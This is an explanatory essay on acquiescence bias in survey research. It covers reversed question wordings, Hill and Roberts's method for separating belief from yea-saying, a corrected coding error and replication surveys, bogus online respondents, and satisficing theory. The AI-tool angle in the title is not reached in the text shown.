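# Acquiescence bias: why people agree with survey statements, and what it means for "I have reviewed this" confirmations in AI tools

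## What is acquiescence, and how is it told apart from real agreement?

Surveys often measure opinion by asking people whether they agree with a statement. Some people tend to agree whatever the statement is. Survey researchers call this tendency acquiescence, or yea-saying, and have studied it for almost a century because it can make a belief look far more common than it is.

In work from 1981, the survey researchers Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser exposed acquiescence by wording one claim in two opposite ways. One version was that "individuals are more to blame than social conditions" for crime and lawlessness in the country, and the other was that social conditions are more to blame than individuals. Anyone who agrees with one should disagree with the other, so the share agreeing with the first should match the share disagreeing with the second. According to Kalton and Schuman, in *Effect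 of the Question on Survey Responses*, 59.6% agreed with the first but only 43.2% disagreed with the second. A newspaper could have reported either that most Americans blame individuals for crime or that most do not, depending on which version it used.

Agreeing with the positive-keyed version of a statement expresses the belief under study, while agreeing with the negative-keyed version denies it. These labels don't depend on the statement's tone or on whether it contains a "not". The wording gap is the share of people who endorse the belief when given the positive-keyed version minus the share who endorse it when given the negative-keyed version. For the crime question, the gap is 16.4 percentage points.

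Krosnick (1999), in *Survey Research*, a review of the field, defines acquiescence as a tendency to endorse any assertion in a question, "regardless of its content". A person who agrees with ten statements in a row because all ten match their views is therefore not acquiescing. The tendency affects agree-disagree, true-false and yes-no questions, which all present an assertion and offer one answer that accepts it. A question such as "How good is your health: excellent, good, fair or poor?" contains no assertion to accept. Researchers often use the three affected formats because they are easy to write and quick to administer. Hill and Roberts (2022), in *Acquiescence Bias Inflates Estimates of Conspiratorial Beliefs and Political Misperceptions*, examined 28 studies that had asked people about false or conspiratorial claims and found that 27 had used one of these formats.

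### Real agreement, good impressions and careless answers

A single "true" or "agree" doesn't show why the person chose it. Suppose 30% of a sample answers "true" to the false rumour that Barack Obama's health-care law created "death panels", bodies with the power to decide whether a gravely ill person should receive care. Those people might all believe the rumour, they might all have had no idea and picked the agreeable answer, or the group might be any mix of both.

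Reversing the statement separates acquiescence from real agreement. People who believe the original statement change their answer from "true" to "false" when it is reversed, while people who are acquiescing still answer "true".

Reversing a question also separates acquiescence from social desirability bias, the habit of giving answers that make one look good. Pew Research Center's *Writing Survey Questions* notes that people understate their drinking, drug use and tax evasion, and may overstate their churchgoing and charitable giving. These distortions depend on what the question is about. Someone who wants to look like a good citizen says yes to "Did you vote?" and no to "Did you stay at home on election day?", while a yea-sayer says yes to both. *Ineffectiveness of Reverse Wording of Questionnaire Items* makes the same distinction between a "response set", which depends on an item's content,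 and a "response style", which does not. If the flattering answer is also "yes", researchers cannot distinguish the two biases using a single wording.

Careless answering is harder to distinguish from acquiescence. Pure guessing causes little trouble, because a person who answers at random accepts half of all statements and half of their reversals. This pulls every estimate towards 50% but creates no gap between the two wordings. Readers who skim past the word "not" are more of a problem. Plieninger and Heck (2018), in *A New Model for Acquiescence at the Interface of Psychometrics and Cognitive Psychology*, note that this kind of carelessness can raise the number of "agree" answers, although they also cite work finding that acquiescence need not involve inattention.

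Readers who miss the "not" in a negative-keyed statement can produce a gap that looks like acquiescence only when believers outnumber disbelievers. If most people reject a rumour, most readers who miss the "not" will answer "false", as they would to the original version, and be counted as endorsing the rumour. Their mistake raises the negative-keyed figure and produces a gap in the opposite direction from acquiescence. Skimming therefore cannot account for the large positive gaps that exist on some beliefs few people hold. Hill and Roberts also found gaps after excluding respondents who failed an attention check.

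### The four steps of answering

Explaining where acquiescence comes from requires some account of how people answer questions. Krosnick reports wide agreement that answering carefully takes four steps. The person interprets the question, searches memory for relevant information, combines what comes to mind into a judgement, and reports it by choosing one of the available answers.

To interpret the crime statement, a person has to decide what "social conditions" covers, which could be poverty, schools, policing or all of them. They might then recall a burglary down the street and a news item about unemployment, and have to weigh these against each other to reach a judgement. Reporting that judgement is a separate step because it may not fit the options. Somebody who concludes "mostly individuals, though it depends on the crime" still has to say "agree" or "disagree".

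Researchers disagree about where in this sequence acquiescence arises, and Plieninger and Heck describe two positions. Weijters and colleagues place it in the last step, as a matter of how people use the answer categories. Knowles and Condon place it earlier, as a failure to reconsider a statement that one has provisionally accepted. *Modeling Wording Effects Does Not Help in Recovering Uncontaminated Person Scores* explains that, on Knowles and Condon's account, people automatically accept a statement in the process of understanding it. Reconsidering whether to reject it comes afterwards and takes some effort, so people who don't reach that step agree.

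The dispute also concerns whether a yea-sayer has an opinion to report. If acquiescence occurs at the last step, the person may well have a genuine opinion that the chosen answer misreports, but if it occurs earlier, there may be no opinion behind the answer.

### Ways of detecting it

The most direct method is to put both opposites to the same person. Somebody who agrees with "I enjoy socializing" and also with "I don't enjoy socializing" has contradicted themselves, and the contradiction leans towards agreement. Not every such contradiction is acquiescence, since people slip up in the other direction too. Averaging over seven studies, Krosnick found that 22% of people agreed with both a statement and its reversal, while 10% disagreed with both. The surplus of 12 points is the part that points to acquiescence. (If everyone gives an answer, this surplus is exactly equal to the wording gap,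 because people who answer consistently add the same amount to both sides of the subtraction.)

Personality psychologists use this idea in long questionnaires. They write some items so that "agree" indicates a trait and others so that it indicates the trait's absence, then add up each person's agreement before rescoring any items. On a balanced scale, which has equal numbers of both kinds, a person with no general tendency to agree or disagree should score near the middle, whatever their personality. This is the only method on this list that gives each individual an acquiescence score.

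Such scores can change what a scale appears to measure. *Psychometric re-evaluation of the locus of control short scale (IE-4)* examined a German questionnaire on how far people feel in control of their own lives. Once the analysis allowed for acquiescence, the answers fitted a single underlying trait. This correction is only possible with reversed items. Earlier research on authoritarianism had found that people with less schooling were more authoritarian. In *The American Voter*, a 1960 study of US elections, Campbell and colleagues explained that the scale counted agreement as authoritarianism, and people with less schooling acquiesced more.

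A person asked both questions may notice, remember their earlier answer and make the later one fit, which hides the effect. Many supposed opposites are also not contradictory. Plieninger and Heck give "I am happy" and "I am sad" as an example of the pairs researchers use, but both can be somewhat true of the same person in the same week.

Assigning the two versions at random to different people avoids the first of these problems, since nobody sees both. Pew Research Center explains that random assignment makes the two groups essentially identical, so a significant difference between their answers must come from the wording. A large difference shows that many people would have answered "agree" to either version, but it doesn't identify them, so a researcher still can't tell whether a particular respondent meant their answer.

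A researcher can also compare an agree-disagree question with a forced-choice question, which states both views and asks respondents which is closer to their own. Schuman and Presser included a forced-choice version in their crime experiment. If more people agree that individuals are to blame for crime than choose individuals over social conditions in the forced-choice version, the excess looks like acquiescence. Pew prefers the forced-choice format for its surveys.

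This comparison, though, measures acquiescence accurately only if the forced-choice figure is itself correct, and nobody has an independent record of what people believe to check it against. In a forced choice, people may favour whichever option comes first or last. Kalton and Schuman add that spelling out the alternative can introduce new issues and so change the choice people face, in which case the two versions are different questions.

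One method uses no questions at all. Krosnick describes experiments in which people see only the answer options and guess which one the experimenter is imagining. They guess "agree" much more often than "disagree". People who say they are guessing on a true-false question also choose "true" more often than "false". Real agreement cannot explain the first result, because there is no statement to agree with. The preference for "agree" therefore exists, but these experiments give very little evidence of how much it matters when people have a real statement to think about. Someone who guesses "agree" in these experiments may still answer sensibly when asked about crime.

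Researchers can also check for acquiescence with factual questions, because they know the right answers. Krosnick reports that people do better on true-false and yes-no questions when the correct answer is "true" or "yes". Some correct answers therefore come from a tendency to agree rather than from knowledge.

### Separating belief from acquiescence with two numbers

Randomly assigned opposites yield two percentages. Hill and Roberts, political scientists at the University of California, San Diego, propose a simple way to turn them into an estimate of belief and an estimate of bias. They put 53 questions about rumours, conspiracies and political facts to people in the United States and China, each question in two versions, and described the answers like this:

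*answer to the positive-keyed version = belief + d*

*answer to the negative-keyed version = belief − d*

Here *d* is the amount by which acquiescence moves the answer. Both lines count endorsement of the belief, so "true" to the positive-keyed version and "false" to the negative-keyed version both score as endorsement. "Don't know" counts as not endorsing in either version. A leaning towards "true" therefore raises the score in the positive-keyed version and lowers it in the negative-keyed one. Averaging the two scores cancels *d* and leaves belief, and half the difference between them is *d*.

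One of their questions concerned the last days of the 2016 presidential campaign. The positive-keyed version stated that on October 28th the director of the FBI had alerted members of Congress to new emails relevant to the investigation of Hillary Clinton's personal server. The negative-keyed version stated that he had kept the discovery to himself and had not alerted them. In a US survey of 2,055 people in December 2020, 64% endorsed the claim in its positive-keyed version and 22% in its negative-keyed version. So:

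- estimated belief is (64 + 22) / 2 = 43%;
- *d* is (64 − 22) / 2 = 21 points;
- the wording gap is 64 − 22 = 42 points.

The claim is true. A researcher who had asked only the positively keyed version would have concluded that nearly two-thirds of Americans knew about the emails.

The same calculation can be done as a regression, a standard statistical method for relating one quantity to others. The analyst codes the version as +1 or −1. The intercept then estimates belief, and the coefficient on the version estimates *d*. The analyst can also test whether some groups acquiesce more than others by adding respondents' characteristics to the regression and letting the effect of the version vary with them.

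Papers on acquiescence report different quantities, so anyone comparing their figures has to check which one each paper uses. Krosnick's review puts the average effect at about 10%, based partly on the whole gap between two wordings. Across ten studies, 52% of people agreed with an assertion and 42% disagreed with its opposite. Hill and Roberts report averages of *d*, which is half the gap. Their typical value of 7 to 9 points looks slightly smaller than Krosnick's 10, but it corresponds to a whole gap of roughly 15 to 18 points. Comparisons with a forced-choice question also correspond to *d*, because they capture the effect of acquiescence in only one of the two versions.

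The method also assumes that acquiescence pushes equally hard in both versions, which Hill and Roberts themselves call untested. The estimate of belief depends on this assumption, but the wording gap does not. Suppose acquiescence had added 30 points to the positive-keyed answer about the emails and taken only 12 from the negative-keyed one. The gap would still be 42 points, but true belief would be 34%, nine points lower than the formula gives. Hill and Roberts therefore recommend that researchers publish the results for each version alongside any corrected figure.

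### When the opposite is not quite the opposite

Some pairs of statements in this study don't contradict each other, so a gap between the two versions can reflect logic rather than acquiescence. For example, the positive-keyed version of one conspiracy theory stated that certain US officials planned the attacks of September 11, 2001, while the negative-keyed version stated that officials had tried to prevent them. A person who thinks that officials did neither can consistently reject both statements. But the scoring counts rejection of the negative-keyed version as belief in the conspiracy, which inflates the negative-keyed figure. This was the only one of the 53 questions on which the negative-keyed figure was higher than the positive-keyed one, by 12.5 points.

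The question about the FBI director is also inexact, because its negative-keyed version combines two claims, that he kept the discovery to himself and that he did not alert Congress. A statement with two claims is easier to reject than a statement with one, and every rejection counts as endorsing the original. Consistent respondents would therefore have produced a higher figure for the negative-keyed version, but the actual figure was 42 points lower.

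A neighbouring question, which avoids the problem, stated that two days before the election the director told Congress that a newer batch of emails had changed his conclusion that Clinton should face no charges. The negative-keyed version differs only by the words "DID NOT". The claim was endorsed by 44% of those who saw the positive version and 11% of those who saw the negative one, which gives an estimated belief of 27.5%, a *d* of 16.5 points and a gap of 33 points.

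Hill and Roberts also tested the objection across the whole set. They judged 35 of their pairs to be unambiguous opposites and 18 to be doubtful. If loose wording were creating the effect, the doubtful pairs should show more of it, but their *d* averaged 7.3 points, compared with 8.9 for the unambiguous pairs. The difference of 1.6 points is smaller than its standard error of 1.8, and it shrinks to 0.1 once the analysis accounts for the country of the sample, so it is not good evidence that exact negation increases acquiescence. The comparison does show that inexact negation does not produce the gaps.

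Even a perfect negation is harder to read, and rejecting it means denying a denial, the sort of double negative that Pew advises questionnaire writers to avoid. Confused respondents might answer "don't know", which would lower the negative-keyed figure without any acquiescence. The best evidence against this explanation comes from pairs of statements that don't use "not", such as the crime statements. Hill and Roberts asked people in China how likely it was, from 0 to 100, that economic growth in 2015 was above 6.5%, or alternatively that it was below 6.5%, and offered extra money for accurate answers. On the Chinese questions of this kind, people overestimated the likelihood of whichever statement they saw, with gaps of between 9 and 27 points. Negation may add to the effect in some surveys, but the effect also occurs without it.

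### A small shift in every answer, or some answers replaced

The formula with *d* doesn't specify how acquiescence affects an individual answer. Plieninger and Heck distinguish two possibilities. Acquiescence might shift every answer a little towards agreement, so that a person who would have said "strongly disagree" says "disagree" instead. Or it might replace only some answers, so that the person responds to the content of most questions but agrees with a few regardless of content.

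If acquiescence is a shift towards agreement, its opposite is nay-saying, a shift towards disagreement, and people who agree too much should be much less likely than others to disagree too much. Two earlier studies that Plieninger and Heck cite found correlations of .28 and −.16 between the two tendencies, neither of which is the strong negative correlation that a shift implies. If acquiescence is instead replacement, the opposite of a yea-sayer is someone who answers every question based on its content.

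Plieninger and Heck used their replacement model to reanalyse the answers of 500 German university students to a 96-item personality questionnaire, half of whose items were reversed. They estimated that an average student gave a replaced answer only 3% of the time (4% when they analysed one of the six personality scales alone), though the rate was higher for a few items and reached 14% for one. When they scored the same students with a conventional shift model, the two sets of acquiescence scores correlated at just .36, so a study's conclusions about who acquiesces may depend on which model it uses. Part of that disagreement came from other differences between the models. The correlation rose to .75 when they built a shift model on the same statistical framework as their own. Plieninger and Heck do not claim to have ruled out the shift model.

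The choice of account affects survey estimates. If replacement is the right account of the emails question, 42% of respondents would have said "true" to either version, and the other 58% answered from belief. The 22% who rejected the negative-keyed version must all come from that 58%, so the share of believers among people who answered on the content is 22/58, or 38%, compared with 43% from the averaging formula. For the question about charges, the share is 11/67, or 16%, compared with 27.5%. Averaging the two versions in effect counts half of the yea-sayers as believers, which distorts the estimate little when about half the public holds the belief but a lot when hardly anyone does.

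## How large is the effect, and how well does it replicate?

Krosnick's average of about 10% is based on four kinds of evidence. The first two are the 10-point wording gap between opposite statements (52% against 42%) and the 12-point surplus among people who answered both (22% against 10%). In another eight studies, 14% more people agreed with a statement than chose the same view in a forced-choice question. Across more than 40 studies, answers to opposite statements had an average correlation of −.22, whereas perfectly consistent answers would give one close to −1.

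The first three figures are all differences in percentage points, but they measure different things, so they can't be rounded together to "about 10%". The 10 and the 12 are whole wording gaps, while the 14 corresponds to *d*, the effect in one version. If acquiescence had the same effect in both versions, a *d* of 14 would mean a wording gap of 28 points, more than twice what the other methods give. Differences in the studies' topics may explain some of that discrepancy, and the forced-choice format itself may explain some. The safer reading of this older evidence is a wording gap of 10 to 12 points, so a single agree-disagree question overstates support for its statement by 5 or 6 points.

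The correlation cannot be converted into percentage points. If 22 people out of a hundred agree with both statements, 10 disagree with both, and the other 68 answer consistently, 34 on each side, the correlation is −.38. If the contradictions were instead split evenly, with 16 people agreeing with both statements and 16 disagreeing with both, there would be no surplus of agreement, yet the correlation would still be −.36. A weak correlation is a sign that many people contradict themselves, or that the statements weren't really opposites, but we can learn very little from it about which way people lean.

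Krosnick reports comparable effects for true-false and yes-no questions. He also notes that people's answers to factual questions conflict with other informants' reports more often when the answer is "yes", so some of the extra yeses are probably mistakes.

### Fifty-three questions about facts and rumours

The size of the effect varied a great deal across the 53 questions that Hill and Roberts asked, which an average does not show. They ran six surveys in the United States and China, using four suppliers: Lucid, a marketplace for paid survey-takers; Mechanical Turk, Amazon's site for small online jobs; the survey firm Qualtrics; and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago that recruits its panel by random sampling. On 52 of the questions, more people endorsed the belief in the positive-keyed version. The exception was the question about the September 11 attacks, and Hill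 and Roberts suspect that their own phrasing was the reason.

The largest gap among the rumours was 43 points, on a question asking people in China whether Barack Obama was born outside the United States. Americans, by contrast, gave nearly the same answer to both versions of a claim that the Chinese government had created the coronavirus as a weapon. Hill and Roberts suggest that familiarity may explain part of the difference, because many of the rumours they used in China were about American politics.

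Some of the gaps in between would have changed a news report. In one survey, 80% of Americans agreed that presidential candidates should accept a narrow defeat, but only 52% disagreed with the reversed statement, that candidates need not accept one. A reporter with only the first figure could describe a consensus, when the second points to a divided country. On a question about whether ordinary people sometimes need to be "a little violent" to make sure votes are counted correctly, the figures were 24% and 12%. That gap is smaller in percentage points, but it doubles the apparent number of people who condone violence.

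Hill and Roberts write that acquiescence sometimes causes overestimates of 40 or 50 percentage points, but figures of that size fit the gap between results from two opposite wordings of a question. By their formula, the error in the positive-keyed wording, where agreeing indicates belief, is only half that gap, so even the question about Obama's birthplace overstated belief by about 21 points.

They also paid some people extra for correct answers to factual questions, and the gaps were about as large as those for the rumours. Payment gives people a reason to report what they believe instead of what seems agreeable, so it seems unlikely that the gaps come mainly from people who knew the answer and said something else. However, payment doesn't help people answer correctly if they have no idea, for example, how fast the economy grew last year.

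The gap also varied between headlines. Hill and Roberts reused a set of headlines from an earlier study of fake news in the 2016 election. About half were false stories that several mainstream articles had mentioned. For these well-known false stories, the gap was about zero when the story didn't suit the respondent's political side and about 6 points when it did. Across all the headlines, it was 14 to 16 points, so the remaining headlines, which included true ones, must have had gaps of well over 20 points on average.

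So the same people leaned heavily towards "true" on some claims and hardly at all on others. But a gap of zero doesn't prove that nobody acquiesced, because mistakes by readers who missed the word "not" may have cancelled out some yea-saying.

### A coding error and two new surveys

Hill and Roberts originally reported that people with less education acquiesced more, as Campbell and colleagues had found in *The American Voter*. But Hill and Roberts's result came from a data error. In the US survey of December 2020, Lucid had recorded the education of 14 of the 2,055 respondents as −3105, its code for "none of the above", and the analysis treated this code as a real value on an eight-level scale.

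A regression line depends most on the people furthest from the average, and these 14 were about 3,000 steps below everyone else. The estimated effect of education was therefore, in practice, a comparison between them and the rest of the sample. The estimate was statistically significant, but its small size suggested an error. Each step of education appeared to reduce the gap by one hundredth of a percentage point, so the least and most educated people would have differed by less than a tenth of a point.

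Cruz, Bouyamourn and Ornstein (2026) report in *Survey Quality and Acquiescence Bias* that they found the error while trying to reproduce the results as part of an organised replication event in 2024. They told Hill and Roberts, who published a corrigendum in January 2025. Once Hill and Roberts treated the 14 values as missing, the link with education reversed, and people with more education now appeared to acquiesce more. The wording gaps remained. Hill and Roberts called the new result surprising, given the earlier literature, and said it deserved further study.

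The effect was also large. In the corrected data, each step of education widened the gap by 2.2 points, or about 15 points between the lowest level and the highest. People who reported a postgraduate degree were more likely than anyone else to endorse false stories, both those favorable to Democrats and those favorable to Republicans, so partisanship could not explain the effect.

Cruz and colleagues considered three explanations. Some people on Lucid may have claimed degrees they didn't have while clicking through the survey for money. Educated people might also have deferred to the researchers, remembering the controversies of 2016 but trusting the researchers to have got the details right, such as which debate a remark came from. Finally, educated people might have guessed because they were reluctant to admit ignorance. In the original survey, postgraduates had answered "not sure" about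 32% of the time, compared with 45% for people with no more than a high school education.

To decide between these, Cruz and colleagues preregistered a repeat of the experiment and ran it in August 2025 on two panels, Lucid (now owned by Cint) and Bovitz's Forthright. Earlier research had found better answers on Forthright, and the researchers could check what people there said about their education against Bovitz's records. Each person judged about 20 claims, including eight new ones about the 2024 election.

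| Survey | Respondents | Wording gap, in points | Change in the gap per step of education |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hill and Roberts, Lucid, 2020 (corrected) | 1,400 | 14.7 | +2.2 |
| Cruz and colleagues, Lucid/Cint, 2025 | 2,193 | 11.7 | +1.2 |
| Cruz and colleagues, Bovitz, 2025 | 3,036 | 4.9 | −0.3 (not significant) |

(The first row leaves out people who support neither party, as the original analysis did. All three gaps count "not sure" as half an endorsement, which makes no difference if people choose it equally often in both versions.)

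The fairest comparison is between the two 2025 surveys, which used the same claims in the same month. The gap on Lucid was more than twice the gap on Bovitz. The link with education appeared again on Lucid but not on Bovitz, as one would expect if false claims about degrees had produced it. Acquiescence still replicated on Bovitz, the better panel. The gap there was 4.9 points with a standard error of 0.5, which is very unlikely to be chance, though it is only a third of the original figure.

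Cruz and colleagues used the new claims about 2024 to test the deference explanation. If educated people had deferred because their memories were vague, the effect should have weakened on a recent story that everybody had heard. They used the rumour that immigrants in Springfield, Ohio, were eating pets. In one version of the statement, the city manager had confirmed receiving credible reports of this, and in the other the manager had denied it. In the Bovitz sample, belief in the false claim fell from roughly 35% among the least educated to roughly 25% among postgraduates, with no significant difference between the wordings at any level of education. In the Lucid sample, belief differed by nearly 25 points between the wordings, but only among people who said they had a postgraduate degree. People who scored higher on a short test of political knowledge did not acquiesce more or less than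 others.

This is good evidence against one kind of deference, in which well-informed people trust a researcher on details they have forgotten. It does not rule out deference that is equally common at every level of education, because that would produce a gap unrelated to schooling.

Reluctance to say "not sure" did not explain the link with education either. Cruz and colleagues offered that option to a random part of each sample, and on Bovitz more education was not associated with more acquiescence, whether or not people had the option. Oddly, the wording gap on Bovitz was largest when people could say "not sure", even though those who would otherwise have guessed "true" might have been expected to choose it.

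### How much of it is fraud or inattention?

Hill and Roberts excluded people who failed an attention check, but Cruz and colleagues kept everyone and compared them. They asked people to read a short passage about a local policy on stadium licences and answer three questions about it. On Lucid, 41% of people answered all three correctly, and on Bovitz 66% did.

At an average level of education, the estimates imply a gap on Lucid of about 17 points among people who got every attention-check question wrong, 13 among those who got some right and 9 among those who got them all right. Inattention clearly matters, but attentive people on Lucid still had a larger gap than attentive people on Bovitz, where it was about 5 points. A weak trace of the false link with education remained even among Lucid respondents who passed the whole check.

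Kennedy, Hatley and colleagues at Pew analysed more than 60,000 interviews from six online sources in *Assessing the Risks to Online Polls From Bogus Respondents* (2020). They classed a respondent as bogus if the person took the survey more than once, reported living outside the United States, gave several irrelevant answers to open questions, or approved of everything. Bogus respondents made up 4% to 7% of the samples that anyone could sign up for, compared with 1% of the two panels that recruited people by random sampling of home addresses.

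Of these respondents, 78% approved of Donald Trump's performance as president, and 84% approved of Obama's health-care law. Some of this follows from the definition, since approving of everything was one way to be classed as bogus. But Kennedy and colleagues found that even among people who had taken the survey more than once and did not approve of everything, 80% approved of the health-care law, compared with about half the public at the time.

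In that study, 84% of the bogus respondents passed the attention check, which was an instruction to choose "Silver" if they were paying attention. Many of them read well enough to get through the survey but had no interest in answering truthfully, so "inattentive" is the wrong word for them.

In a more recent Pew study, *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls*, Mercer (2026) analysed 11,114 interviews from November 2024 with people from Lucid, the marketplace that produced the large gaps. He found that 7% of respondents answered "yes" to at least ten of 15 yes-no questions. An earlier Pew study asked 16 such questions, many about rare characteristics, and found that 8% of people in opt-in samples said "yes" to ten or more, compared with 1% to 2% in panels based on random sampling.

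Mercer also included trap questions. He asked people whether they used Fizzypress, a social media platform that doesn't exist, whether they had received payments from a railway agency that closed in 1920, and whether they had visited the International Space Station. Ten percent said they had visited the station, and 18% failed at least one trap question. Removing those people reduced the share of extreme yea-sayers from 7% to 1%.

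That reduction is partly circular, because the traps catch people who say "yes". But removing the same people also reduced a different error, the tendency to favour whichever answer came first, from an average of 7 points to 3.

Respondents can have a financial reason to say "yes", because researchers often look for people with a particular job, illness or shopping habit, and a "yes" to an early question can qualify someone for a paid survey. Reporting an unusual degree may help in the same way. In Mercer's sample, the share of people caught by the traps was 11 points higher among college graduates than among people with some college education, which fits Cruz and colleagues' explanation for their puzzle about education.

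Screening can also backfire. Some pollsters keep only respondents whose names and addresses match an official list of voters. When Mercer tried this, the share of extreme yea-sayers rose from 7% to 12%, because yea-sayers were also more likely to agree to give their details. The people who refused were mostly genuine, and only 3% of them were extreme yea-sayers, compared with 12% of those who agreed.

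If 7% of a sample answer "true" to everything and the rest answer from belief, the wording gap is 7 points, more than half of the 11.7-point gap on Lucid in 2025. That is also close to 6.8 points, the difference between the gaps on Lucid and Bovitz. The match may be partly luck, since a person can answer dishonestly without saying "yes" ten times out of 15, and the two panels may differ in other ways. Still, around half of the acquiescence on Lucid probably came from people who were not trying to answer truthfully.

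Fraud doesn't account for the rest. Attentive people on Bovitz had a gap of about 5 points, and Hill and Roberts report acquiescence in samples from all their suppliers, including NORC. The studies behind Krosnick's averages are also too old for online fraud to explain them. Schuman and Presser found a gap of 16 points on their crime statements before people could sign up online to take polls for money.

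Some online samples show hardly any acquiescence. Sadurska (2021), in *Do people have a tendency to agree on anonymous surveys administered online?*, gave a personality test to 703 people in the United States. They agreed more than they disagreed, but many items on such a test describe traits that most people want and may well have. The test included fifteen pairs of items with opposite meanings, such as telling the truth and telling a lot of lies. The average answer to these was 0.03 on a scale from −3 (strongly disagree) to +3 (strongly agree), which shows almost no general tendency to agree. Plieninger and Heck's very low estimate for German students also came from a personality questionnaire. People know more about themselves than about a presidential debate four years ago, which may be why wording sways them less on personality questions.

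### Why acquiescence can change percentages but not variance

A Finnish study appears to contradict all of this. In *Measurement error when surveying issue positions*, Backström, Cernat and colleagues (2025) asked 3,175 people for their opinion of ten political proposals, twice, about ten days apart. They estimated that about 76% of the variance in answers came from real differences of opinion, 23% from random error, and less than 1% from acquiescence and the number of points on the scale combined.

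However, variance measures how far apart people's answers are, so it doesn't change when everyone's answers shift by the same amount. For example, four people's honest answers on a scale from 0 to 100 might be 20, 40, 60 and 80, with an average of 50. If acquiescence adds 10 to every answer, they become 30, 50, 70 and 90. The average rises to 60, but the distances between the answers stay the same, so acquiescence explains none of the variance.

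In practice, some people acquiesce more than others. If this has nothing to do with what they believe, then

*variance of answers = variance of beliefs + variance of d*

leaving random error aside. Suppose that *d* averages 10 points with a standard deviation of 3, and that beliefs have a standard deviation of 25. The variances are 9 and 625, so acquiescence makes up 9/634, or 1.4%, of the total. A pollster's estimate would be wrong by 10 points all the same. A finding of less than 1% is thus compatible with a serious error in percentages.

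The Finnish study also defined acquiescence in an unusual way. People rated each proposal on a scale that ran either from good to bad or from bad to good, and Backström and colleagues counted the extra variance when the positive end came first as acquiescence. Nobody rated both a proposal and its opposite. A person who called every proposal good would have given the same answers in both rounds, and that consistency would have counted as real opinion in the model.

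The order of the answers mattered little to respondents in the Finnish study. Averages were mostly similar in both orders, and where they differed, people chose the positive end slightly less often when it came first. Sadurska also found no significant effect when she reversed her answer options. But the Finnish respondents were very unlike Lucid's extreme yea-sayers. They belonged to a long-running panel, had completed two surveys within weeks, and were not paid the way commercial panel members are.

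### Distorted relations between measures

Differences in how much people acquiesce matter most when researchers study how two attitudes are related. If a survey measures both attitudes with statements that all point the same way, yea-sayers score higher on both than people who answer based on the content, so the attitudes appear positively related even if they are not. In the formula, the variance of *d* is added to the covariance of the two measures, from which the correlation is calculated.

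Acquiescence can even reverse the sign of a correlation. Suppose two attitudes have a true correlation of −.10 and each has a standard deviation of 1, and acquiescence, *d*, adds to both measures with a standard deviation of 0.4. The covariance becomes −0.10 + 0.16 = 0.06, and the variance of each measure becomes 1.16. The survey would find a correlation of about +.05, so two slightly opposed attitudes would appear to go together. If acquiescence made up only 1% of the variance, the correlation would be −.09, close to the true value.

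Political scientists often use agree-disagree statements to measure populism, racism, sexism and belief in conspiracies. *Acquiescence Bias and Criterion Validity* (2026), published in *Political Behavior*, reports from 160 tests that acquiescence can severely distort the strength of relations between such measures and can sometimes reverse their direction. The size of acquiescence varied across samples and attitudes, so no single correction will suit every survey. Balanced scales and statistical models are the usual remedies, but the estimated relations changed depending on which of them the researchers used.

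Hill and Roberts found a distortion of this kind in their election headlines. People endorsed well-known false stories more when the stories suited their political side, by 15 points with the positive-keyed version and 8 points with the negative-keyed version. A researcher who used only the positive-keyed version would have estimated nearly twice as large an effect of partisanship on belief as one who used only the negative-keyed version.

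A small number of people who say "yes" to everything can have an even greater effect. For example, if two rare, unrelated beliefs are each held by 5% of honest respondents, and 7% of the sample answers "true" to every statement, about 12% of the sample will endorse each belief. Most of those will be people who always answer "true". The correlation between the two beliefs will be about .57, which would normally count as strong evidence that people who hold one tend to hold the other.

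## Do people agree to save effort?

Dishonest respondents account for only part of acquiescence. One explanation for the rest is that answering carefully takes effort, and honest people often make less effort than they should.

Krosnick proposed this explanation in 1991 and developed it in his 1999 review. Some people take surveys to express themselves or help a government make better decisions, while others signed up without much thought or need the credit for a university course. Even willing respondents get tired as the questions continue. Krosnick argues that many then settle for an answer that seems good enough. He calls this satisficing, a term he borrowed from the economist Herbert Simon.

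### Two ways to do less work

In what Krosnick calls weak satisficing, people still go through all four steps of answering, but less thoroughly. Suppose a survey asks whether people agree that their city should spend more on buses. A respondent who means to consider both sides will usually begin with reasons to agree, because people testing a claim tend to look first for evidence in its favour. She remembers waiting forty minutes in the rain last winter. To consider reasons to disagree, she would have to think about what else the money could pay for, or how empty the buses are at midday. But this is the sixtieth question and she already has a reason to agree, so she agrees without thinking further.

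In strong satisficing, people skip searching their memory and forming a judgement altogether. They skim the question and look to its wording for an answer that is easy to choose and defend. In an agree-disagree question that answer is "agree", because agreeing with somebody is more polite than contradicting them.

Weak and strong satisficing differ in degree, but they lead to different predictions. A weak satisficer still responds to what a statement says, so strictly speaking she isn't agreeing regardless of content. She will agree with a plausible statement but has no reason to agree with an absurd one, however tired she is. A strong satisficer would agree with both.

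Hill and Roberts's results fit weak satisficing better. If a fixed share of respondents had agreed without thinking, they would have added a similar amount to the gap on every question. But the gap was about zero on some well-known false stories and above 40 points on other claims. Strong satisficing could still explain the pattern if people resort to it only on questions they find hard.

A wish to save effort doesn't explain why people lean towards "agree", since ticking "disagree" is just as easy. Krosnick also has to assume that people look for supporting reasons first (in weak satisficing) and that agreeing is polite (in strong satisficing). He has direct evidence for the first assumption from studies that timed people's answers or asked them to list their thoughts. The second assumption makes his account similar to the theory that people agree out of deference.

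### When people should cut corners

Krosnick argues that people are more likely to satisfice when the task is difficult, their ability is low or their motivation is low. Obscure wording, an answer that is hard to recall, an interviewer who reads too fast or a child shouting in the next room can make a question difficult. Motivation depends on how tired people are, whether they enjoy thinking, whether they care about the topic, whether they believe the survey will do any good, and how the interviewer behaves.

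Ability here includes intelligence, practice in thinking about the topic, and having already formed a judgement about it. Someone who takes the bus every day may therefore be better able to answer a question about buses than a brilliant physicist who has never been on one.

Krosnick has also suggested that the conditions may multiply each other's effects, so that a hard question affects an able person little but a struggling person a lot. If so, simplifying a question would mainly help the people who find it hardest, whereas if the effects just add up, it would help everyone about equally. Sturgis and Brunton-Smith (2023), in *Personality and Survey Satisficing*, cite a systematic review in which only one in five of the studies that looked for such an interaction found one, so for now it is safer to assume that the effects add up.

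### Does understanding a statement mean accepting it?

People who stop thinking early may also end up agreeing because understanding an idea already involves accepting it. Spinoza held this view and thought that rejecting an idea is an extra step. Descartes thought that a person can understand an idea without taking a view on it and decide afterwards whether it is true. People who have time to finish thinking reach the same beliefs under either theory, but interrupting them should help tell the theories apart. If Spinoza was right, interrupted people should believe falsehoods they would otherwise have rejected, but should be no worse at recognizing truths.

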